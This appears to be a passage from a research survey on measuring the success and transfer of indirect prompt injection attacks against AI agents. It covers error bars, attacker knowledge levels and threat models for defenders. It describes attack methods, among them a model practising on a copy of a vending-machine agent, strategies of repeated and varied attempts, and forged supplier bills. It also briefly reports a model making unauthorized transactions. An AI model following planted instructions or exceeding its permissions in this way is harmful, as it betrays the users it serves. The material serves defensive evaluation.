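Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula for error bars fails on small tests. When no attempt succeeds, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if zero successes proved that the attack never works. They recommend methods such as the Wilson interval, which still give a sensible range.

For independent cases, the upper limit is easy to work out. An attack with true success rate p fails in all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

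p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An attack that fails in all 20 independent cases could still have a true success rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Under Kaur's approach, 20 failures in a row are strong evidence against a very effective attack, because they are about 840 times less likely if the true success rate is 30% than if it is 2%. But they are nearly as likely at 2% as at 1%, so 20 cases are too few to detect that difference, which would matter to an attacker who sends thousands of emails.

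Correlation weakens the result further. Zero successes in 80 independent cases would put the limit at 3.7%. If the cases come from four suites with r = 0.2, using the effective number of 17 in the formula raises the limit to about 16%. Kaur calls this substitution a rough heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between suites and gives a limit of about 10% with the same r. The researchers have to take r from other experiments, because a test with no successes shows no variation between suites.

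Hofer and colleagues recorded no successes against GPT-5 on Travel in 480 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.6%, but they used only 20 pairs and four wrappers. If only the pairs are independent, the limit is 14%, which is higher than the roughly 6% success rate in the other suites.

Counting broken pairs uses more of the information. The same wrappers broke 24 of the 60 pairs outside Travel at least once. If Travel's 20 pairs were equally vulnerable and independent, the probability that all of them would resist is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. But those pairs combine only five user tasks with four goals. In the extreme case where pairs with the same goal either all break or all resist, the probability rises to 0.6⁴, or 13%. Travel's lack of broken pairs is probably not just luck, but the 480 failures are much weaker evidence than they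 appear to be. The published breakdown of the single-task attack by suite covers only Qwen3-4B, so the informed control for Travel on GPT-5 is also missing.

### Resampling and repeated runs

Formulas for the uncertainty of a transfer ratio get complicated when cases are correlated, so many researchers use resampling instead. In the ordinary version, the researcher draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. When cases are grouped into suites, the researcher should draw whole suites instead of individual cases, so that the simulated tests vary as much as tests in new workplaces would.

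Four suites are too few for resampling to work well. Drawing four suites from four with replacement can produce only 35 different combinations. Qiu measured the resulting error on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, by drawing 40 tasks from fewer and fewer repositories. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, and 53% with two. With one repository, they never did, because every draw returns the same tasks and the interval has no width.

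Qiu solves this by estimating r from earlier results and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)r. Published results from ten earlier systems were enough to restore coverage to about 95%, even with one repository. Attack researchers could do the same with suite-by-suite results from earlier attacks. For four suites of 20 cases each and an r of 0.2, the interval should be about 2.2 times as wide as the ordinary one.

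Repeated runs reduce a different kind of uncertainty. A language model may resist an attack once and give in the next time. If researchers run each of n independent cases K times, Miller shows that the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance between cases in their true success rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs shrink only the W term. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per case cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it in half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Only more cases can reduce the rest.

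Researchers should average the runs for each case before they calculate error bars. Counting 20 cases run 24 times each as 480 independent cases makes a result look far more certain than it is. Kaur extends the rule to attackers who learn from each attempt. If an attacker revises a text a hundred times against one target, that campaign counts as one trial, because each draft depends on the target's reply to the previous one.

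Testing one attack text six times measures how reliable that text is. Measuring how much the method depends on luck requires developing the attack more than once, for example through four separate searches. A study of universal attacks needs many searches, because each search yields only one text for the whole benchmark.

### Leaks and distortions

A leak gives the attack information about the held-out cases, which makes transfer look better than it is. Shared templates are a common cause. Qiu first split a set of math problems within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions used for planning also appeared in the held-out set in an easier or harder version. Splitting by original question left the main result almost unchanged but made a secondary one worse. An agent benchmark has the same flaw if a goal is in the development set and a paraphrase of it is in the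 test set.

Information can also leak when the attacker writes the test text. In the eight-pair comparison by Chen and colleagues, RL-Hammer had not trained on the test pairs, but it received details of each pair's tools before it wrote an attack. SAVOR's writer likewise received the user's request. Goals that contain a file number or another private detail also leak information. To test whether an attack works without knowledge of an item, researchers must remove that item from the goal and the writer's input as well as from the training cases.

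Public benchmarks can also leak into models' training data. AgentDojo came out in June 2024 and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues could argue that their models had not been trained on it. Researchers can't make that argument for models trained on more recent data. A target model trained on the benchmark may recognize its attacks and resist them unusually well, which lowers the success rate. The success rate may instead rise if the model writing the attacks was trained on the tools and tasks of a suite that the researchers believe they have held out. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep private test collections under controlled access. A team can also write a new suite and run its tests before publishing it.

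Some distortions come from the benchmark's own software. Agent Security Bench, for example, forces the attacker's tool to be available. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this feature in October 2025 and let GPT-4o choose from the full list of tools, which still included the attacker's, the attack's success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

Forced availability affects estimates of transfer as well as the overall rate. An attacker who knows nothing about the agent's tools may fail because the agent never selects the one the attack needs. Forced availability removes that obstacle for informed and uninformed attackers alike, so the results can understate how much ignorance of the tools hurts an attacker. Hou and colleagues cite this flaw and let the agent select its own tools in OpenClaw-IPI.

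Some flaws don't affect the attack success rate. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also corrected AgentDojo cases in which the planted text overwrote information the user needed, and some overly strict checks of the user's task. GPT-4o's completion rate under attack rose from 61% to 72%, but the attack success rate stayed at 34%.

### What success and failure prove

A single success on a properly held-out case is enough to refute the claim that secrecy prevents an attack. If someone who had no access to a user's request still made the agent transfer money, keeping the request secret was not enough to stop the attack. This doesn't show that secrecy was useless, since an attack with a transfer ratio of 0.4 still loses 60% of its successes. It also doesn't support conclusions about knowledge the attacker did have, such as the tool definitions that Hofer and colleagues gave to every attacker.

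An attack's failure on held-out cases shows only that this attack did not transfer. Another attacker might have used more varied development cases, a better model to write the text, or more tries. On Qwen3-4B, for example, hiding the user's task appeared to remove about 70% of the danger when GPT-5 mini wrote the universal attack, but that protection disappeared when GPT-5 wrote the attacks.

To support a claim that secrecy protects an agent, researchers would need to show that several kinds of strong attackers do badly without the secret information, and that attackers with the same resources do well on the same cases when they have it. They should also report how the transfer ratio changes as the attack writer improves.

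## What attackers can find out, and what a threat model should assume

Keeping a fact secret protects an agent only if attackers can't learn it some other way. A threat model (a defender's statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do) therefore has to begin with what outsiders can find out and how much effort that takes.

### Ways to learn about a target

Tool makers publish the names, parameters and descriptions of their tools because developers can't use them otherwise. With an open-source agent, an attacker can also read the system prompt and the code that labels each message. OpenClaw labelled group-chat messages as coming from the user, and anyone could have noticed this just by reading the code.

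If the agent is a commercial product, an attacker can open an account, connect a fake mailbox and watch how the agent handles planted emails. The attacker can test every draft of an attack against the hidden prompt and the filters, even if they never see either.

An attacker who can't buy the target may be able to build a copy. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test on an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-Red, to find attacks, and gave it a description of the system and a simulated agent that closely mirrored the real one. GPT-Red could see which tools the simulated agent called. After practicing on the simulated agent, it achieved all three of its goals on the live machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order.

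OpenAI accurately describes this as an attack with incomplete knowledge of the agent's model and software, but a close working copy makes up for much of the missing knowledge. An ordinary customer would have to build a copy by watching the machine from outside, and OpenAI doesn't report how well GPT-Red would have done with a rougher one.

Some people know the target through their dealings with it. A supplier knows its own invoice numbers and which of the target's employees approves payments, and a former employee may remember which tools the assistant has. A criminal who breaks into the supplier's mailbox learns what the supplier knows.

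An attacker can also predict a user's requests from the user's habits. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who regularly asks for a summary of unread emails. An attacker who knows this habit only has to send the user an email.

Earlier attempts are a less reliable source of information. An attacker can tell that an attack succeeded when the money or stolen file arrives, but usually gets no response after a failure, whatever the cause.

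| What the attacker wants to know | Where an outsider can learn it | What is harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Documentation, source code, an account with the same product | Tools that a company built for itself |
| Model and defenses | Announcements, tests on the same product | Filters around a private agent |
| User's request | Habits, the subject of the document that carries the text | Exact wording and timing |
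| Stored data | Business dealings with the user | Records that the attacker's role doesn't cover |
| Entry point | Any channel open to the public | Which items the agent will open |
| Results of earlier tries | Visible effects, such as a payment or a reply | Why a text failed |

Most facts about the product are in the middle column, and most facts about one user at one moment are in the last. A company that sells an agent to the public should therefore expect attackers to know how it works, even if they know little about any particular customer.

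### Injections found on the public web

Real attackers may not even bother to learn what is public. In April 2026, Google reported searching for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software looked for well-known phrases, a Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious text, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

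Google sorted what remained by purpose. The right-hand column below is an inference from what each kind of text asks for.

| Kind of injection | What its author had to assume about the reader |
|---|---|
| Prank, such as a change of tone | It is an AI system |
| Guidance for AI-written summaries | It summarizes pages |
| Promotion of the author's business | Its users ask for recommendations |
| Deterrence, such as a link to a page that never finishes loading | It follows links |
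| Data theft | It has private data and a way to send it |
| Deletion of files | It can run commands on the user's machine |

None of these authors needed to know about a particular user, request or file, so a lack of private information did not hold them back. They still used few of the methods available to them. Google found only a few texts aimed at stealing data, and the one it shows looks like a website owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

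Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organized tooling. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A template that appears on many sites is in practice a universal text, since it can't depend on facts about one victim.

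The search method makes this kind of finding more likely, however. Google's software looked for phrases like "if you are an AI", which are typical of texts written for any reader. A forged service charge on an electricity bill contains no such phrase. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email, which is where an attacker who knows the victim would be most likely to write. So although the survey is good evidence that uninformed attackers exist, it does little to show that informed ones are rare.

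Known product flaws give some idea of what a more capable attacker could do. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an injection to extract data without any action by the user. The existence of this flaw does not show that any criminal used it.

### When repetition can replace knowledge

An attacker who lacks a fact can sometimes make up for it with more tries. The victim never sees practice tries, which the attacker runs on their own copy of the agent, but each live try on the victim's agent can alert the victim.

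Repeating an attack has limits. In January 2025, CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 tries. If every case had the same 57% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of all 25 failing would be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached practically 100%. Repeating the attack must therefore help much less in some cases than this calculation assumes.

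A simple model reproduces both figures. Suppose that each try has a 71% chance of success in 80% of the cases and no chance in the other 20%. On average, one try then succeeds 57% of the time, and at least one of 25 tries succeeds 80% of the time. The average already reaches 78% after three tries, so the other 22 add only two points. Real cases probably vary more smoothly, but sending the same text again still won't help much in a resistant case, so the attacker needs a different text or more information.

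Results on a later model follow the same pattern. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a desktop computer. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded about 18% of the time on one attempt and nearly 80% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach almost 80%. Safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts, but it was still over 50%.

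#### Varying the guess

Repeated attempts help more if the attacker tries a different guess at the missing fact each time. Suppose there are ten equally likely user requests, and the attacker has a text for each that works 30% of the time on that request and never on the others. A single text then succeeds 3% of the time. Sending the same text ten times raises that to about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that it was written for the wrong request. Sending all ten texts once each gives 30%, the same as one text from an attacker who knows the request.

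An attacker can use ten texts instead of knowing the answer here, because there are only ten possibilities. Guessing an eight-digit file number would take up to a hundred million. Repeated guessing therefore works well for facts with few likely values, such as the maker of the model or the general kind of request, but poorly for arbitrary identifiers.

#### When a failure ends the attack

Each live try carries a risk of discovery. Shi, Lin and colleagues show Gemini 2.5 recognizing a planted instruction and warning the user, who might then block the sender. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try leads to discovery with probability q, which ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability

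p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p = 2%, an attacker who is never discovered eventually succeeds. If one failure in a hundred leads to discovery, the chance of success is 67%. It falls to 17% if one in ten does, and to 4% if half do. The formula assumes that p is the same across cases, so it overstates the attacker's chances when some cases can never succeed. Still, it suggests that timely warnings can greatly reduce the benefit of repeated attempts, and they work whether or not the attacker knows the target.

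#### Who gets many tries

How many times an attacker can try to manipulate a live agent depends largely on the channel. If an agent sorts its owner's inbox every morning, a stranger can try again every day. A member of a group chat can post repeatedly. A seller in a refund dispute may be able to submit evidence only once, and a supplier caught forging a bill loses the customer.

An attacker who doesn't care which user falls for the text can also put it on a public web page, where every agent that reads the page gives the attacker a new try. The users who receive warnings probably don't know one another, so one user's discovery of the attack does little to protect the others unless the company that runs the agents collects the warnings and acts on them.

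### Full knowledge, partial knowledge or none

Researchers disagree about how much of this to grant the attacker in a test, and each position has a reasonable argument behind it.

#### Granting the whole design

Hofer and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows the whole design. Designs leak, employees change jobs and customers take products apart, so a system that is safe only while its design is secret can suddenly become unsafe. The company may not find out, because copying a tool list leaves the original in place. A defense that withstands an informed attacker should also withstand the same attacker with less information.

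In cryptography, however, the principle relies on a key, which is the only part of the system that must stay secret. The key is random and easy to replace after a leak. An agent has no equivalent. A user's request to pay the electricity bill isn't random, and the user can't replace it after an attacker guesses it. The principle therefore justifies assuming that attackers know the prompts, tools, model and defenses, but it doesn't settle whether to assume they also know what a particular user asked for.

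The main objection to assuming that attackers have full knowledge is that defending against them can make an agent less useful. Withholding tools, for example, stopped the attacks that Sakib and colleagues tested but more than halved the number of user tasks completed. A company might accept that loss to stop a real attacker, but not a hypothetical one who would have to know what the user is thinking.

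This objection is more serious when the transfer ratio is lower. A defender who uses a fully informed attacker's success rate to predict a less informed attacker's will overestimate it by a factor of one over the ratio. For CAISI's held-out requests the ratio was at least 0.81, so the prediction would be at most 23% too high. For the chat formats tested in *ChatInject* the ratio was 0.26, so the prediction would be almost four times the actual rate. Assuming the attacker knows the exact chat format would therefore have changed the result much more than assuming, in a test like CAISI's, that the attacker knows the user's request.

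#### Showing the attacker the conversation

The Arena's organizers let entrants see the whole conversation that their text would interrupt, and describe the results as an upper bound. Seeing the conversation lets entrants spend their time on attacks instead of reconnaissance. It also makes scenarios comparable, because everyone starts with the same information.

The bound applies to an attacker's knowledge but not to their skill. OpenAI rebuilt the Arena internally and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in it. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The scenarios differed from those in its training, but OpenAI had trained it against many defending models, so familiarity with similar targets may have helped it as well as skill. Either way, a real attacker with less information than the Arena's entrants could do better than they did.

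#### Granting what a role would know

Zhang and colleagues give each attacker the knowledge that a vendor, a contributor or a party to a dispute would have. A company can use a test built this way to learn what its suppliers could do to it, and the results reflect the protection it gets from keeping its internal records private.

However, whoever writes down what each role knows can easily get it wrong, as may have happened with the camera seller described earlier. Two suppliers can also share what they know, or a criminal can take over an account with more access than the role in the test. The test result is valid only while the boundaries between roles hold.

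#### Granting nothing about the victim

Shi, Lin and colleagues focus mainly on universal attacks, because an attacker can prepare one with little effort and use it on many people at once. The injections that Google found are consistent with this. A test limited to universal attacks is also easier to run, because the testers don't have to decide what an attacker might have learned.

The filter that Zhang and colleagues tested worked much better against plain orders than against false facts. A company that tested the filter only against generic orders would think it had nearly solved the problem, but an attacker with some knowledge of its business could still use false facts to get past the filter.

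### What the laboratories' test attackers know

The paper by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describes its threat model in unusual detail. The attacker wants a secret from the conversation, such as a passport number. In the formal definition, the attacker knows neither the secret nor the user's request, and looks for a text that works on average across the possible secrets and requests. The section on capabilities, however, assumes the attacker does know the request, as well as some of the tool calls the model might make and the types of data it might retrieve.

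The experiments follow the more generous version. For each combination of secret, format and tool, the team created 2,000 prompts with the same system instructions and user request, such as summarizing the latest email. Only the earlier conversation and the secret changed. The team optimized the planted text on some of these prompts and tested it on others, always assuming that the agent retrieved it.

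This test uses a held-out split of stored data, which AgentDojo lacks, to measure whether an attacker can steal a passport number without having seen the conversation that contains it. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defenses, at least one of three attack methods succeeded on over 70% of 500 unseen examples in every setting. There is no comparison with an attacker who knows the secret, since that attacker would have nothing to steal. The results don't cover requests the attacker doesn't know, which the formal definition includes.

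Two of the three methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. The third, a version of TAP, needs only the outputs. It succeeded close to 100% of the time in nearly all settings, so a strong attack on that model did not require access to the probabilities. The reported rates are slightly inflated because they are for the text that did best on the test set. With fewer than 20 texts per method and 500 examples, choosing the best text could raise a rate near 70% by up to about four percentage points.

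OpenAI is less specific about its current tests. For each of GPT-Red's training environments, the company defined which content GPT-Red could control and what counted as success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these test results for a model released in September. Resistance to indirect injection was 99.79% per query, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's section on prompt injection does not describe what GPT-Red knew about the user's request, the tools or the data.

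The card also includes a test with 1,810 attacks selected from the Arena's 2026 rounds. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The latest attacks date from April, so people probably wrote them for other models. If so, the test measures how well attacks transfer to a new model when attackers could study the scenario but not the target, and Astra might do worse against people who could try their attacks on it and revise them.

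Anthropic reports more about the number of attempts. Digital Applied (2026) summarizes the company's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which includes a test of coding agents against adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The success rate was 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company behind the Arena.

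| Test | Information the attacker has | Tries |
|---|---|---|
| Shi, Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 (2025) | The request, the tools and the type of secret, but not the conversation | Practice on invented conversations, then one text |
| Anthropic's coding test (June 2026) | Feedback, which lets the attack adapt | 200 per scenario |
| OpenAI's vending machine (July 2026) | A description of the system and a close copy | Practice on the copy, then the live agent |
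| OpenAI's GPT-Red tests of Astra (September 2026) | Not specified | Rate per query |
| Arena attacks on Astra (September 2026) | Texts selected from earlier competition rounds | Up to 15 per scenario |

These scores can't be ranked because the attacker's information and the unit of measurement both differ. A score of 8.5% over 15 attempts could mean an average success rate of anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5% per attempt. The possible gap between the two rates grows with the number of attempts. An attack that succeeded on 0.41% of attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios after 200 attempts, if the odds were equal and independent for each attempt. An attack that succeeded in only 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts would be almost harmless.

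When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures, only one had published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, with safeguards on and off. OpenAI's Astra card now includes results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Reporting on the number of attempts is therefore improving, but reporting on what the attacker knows has further to improve. OpenAI has since published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17, and Anthropic has published a newer card, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the same month.

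### Reporting results at several levels

A test team can run the same cases with attackers who know different amounts and publish all the results, rather than choose a single assumption. Four levels of attacker knowledge would cover most of the disagreements above.

| Level | What the attacker has | A real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The goal, published documentation and the name of the product | Someone who posts a web page |
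| Practice | The above, plus free tests on the same product or a copy | A paying customer |
| Role | The above, plus whatever a named role would know | A supplier or contributor |
| Full | The above, plus the exact request, the relevant records and the defenses | An insider, or anyone after a serious leak |

The same model should write the attacks at every level, for the reasons given in the discussion of held-out splits. The team should report success after one live try and after many, and separately report the chance that the agent reads the attack text. It should also name the target model and the attack writer, since a result can go out of date when either changes.

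The difference between the full level and the level at which the defender expects attackers to operate is the value of secrecy. Call the two success rates F and S. Secrecy lowers the attacker's success by F − S, but only while it lasts. If the secret leaks with probability ℓ during the period in question, and the leak counts for the whole period, the defender should expect a rate of

ℓF + (1 − ℓ)S.

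If F = 12%, S = 3% and the chance of a leak is 30%, the expected rate is 5.7%, nearly twice the 3% a defender would estimate by assuming the secret is safe. A defender who hasn't measured S should use F, because the benefit of secrecy is unknown and may be zero.

F is the better guide for irreversible actions, such as sending money abroad or deleting the only copy of a file. If the agent isn't safe enough by that measure, it shouldn't take those actions without a person's approval. S is more useful for deciding what to fix first, since it shows where attackers are likely to succeed now.

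#### A public browser agent

Anyone can subscribe to a public browser agent and practise on it, so its maker should assume that attackers are at least at the practice level. Hiding the system prompt or the design of a filter gives little protection, because attackers can test draft attacks against both. The maker can limit how many suspicious tests one account can run, but an attacker can open several accounts. Shi, Lin and colleagues deliberately assume no such limits in their tests.

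The attacker doesn't know who will visit the page or what they will have asked for, but can guess at the request from the page, since people who send an agent to camera reviews usually want help choosing a camera. A realistic test would therefore give the attack writer the page and several plausible requests, and measure success on requests the writer hasn't seen.

Suppose a text written without knowing the user's request succeeds 0.1% of the time, and one written for the exact request succeeds 0.3% of the time. These figures are invented, but they are of the same order as the 0.21% failure rate that OpenAI reports for Astra. If 100,000 agents read the page in a month, the attacker can expect 100 successes without knowing the requests and 300 knowing them. Keeping requests private would prevent two-thirds of the harm but still leave 100 victims, so the maker can't rely on it when an attacker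 can reach this many agents.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's figures are rates across its test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. GPT-Red is a far better attacker than the people behind most of the injections Google found, so the real rate is lower for now. An agent's maker could improve the estimate by counting how often its agents encounter planted text and how often they follow it.

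#### An internal company assistant

An assistant that only employees can use gives outsiders fewer chances to practise attacks. Its tools, records and approval rules are private, and a stranger may not know it exists. Secrecy can offer more protection here if the company built the assistant itself. If it bought a standard product, attackers can buy the same one, and a flaw like EchoLeak may affect every customer at once.

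The company's attackers also vary much more than the browser agent's. The table uses invented figures to show how the company could combine test results with its own estimates.

| Attacker | Texts per year | Share the agent reads | Success per text read | Successes per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with an email account | 2,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
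| Dishonest supplier | 20 | 90% | 4% | 0.72 | $100,000 | $72,000 |
| Former employee who knows the tools and records | 2 | 90% | 8% | 0.14 | $500,000 | $72,000 |

Strangers succeed most often in this example because they send so many texts, but the other two kinds of attacker cause nearly all the losses. A company that tested only generic attacks would see the top row and conclude that the problem was small. If it tested only attacks made with full knowledge, it would apply the 8% success rate to the strangers' 1,000 texts as well, predict 80 successes a year from strangers alone, and perhaps switch the assistant off.

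The company can use the same table to estimate how much money secrecy saves. Suppose its tests show that strangers would succeed 1% of the time if they knew the private tool list. They would succeed ten times a year and cause $50,000 in losses, so keeping the list private saves $45,000 a year. That justifies some effort to protect the list, but secrecy doesn't stop the supplier, who can forge bills without knowing the tools' names.

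The supplier and the former employee know the business, so the company needs controls that work despite that knowledge, such as requiring an employee's approval before the assistant pays a new account. OpenAI tested a similar rule in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and permissions. Unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4% when the model received a policy on when to ask for approval. OpenAI did not report those cases as injection tests, and a planted text might persuade the model that an employee had already approved the payment. The company would be safer if the payment software enforced the rule, because the supplier's text could then change the assistant's request but not remove the need for approval.
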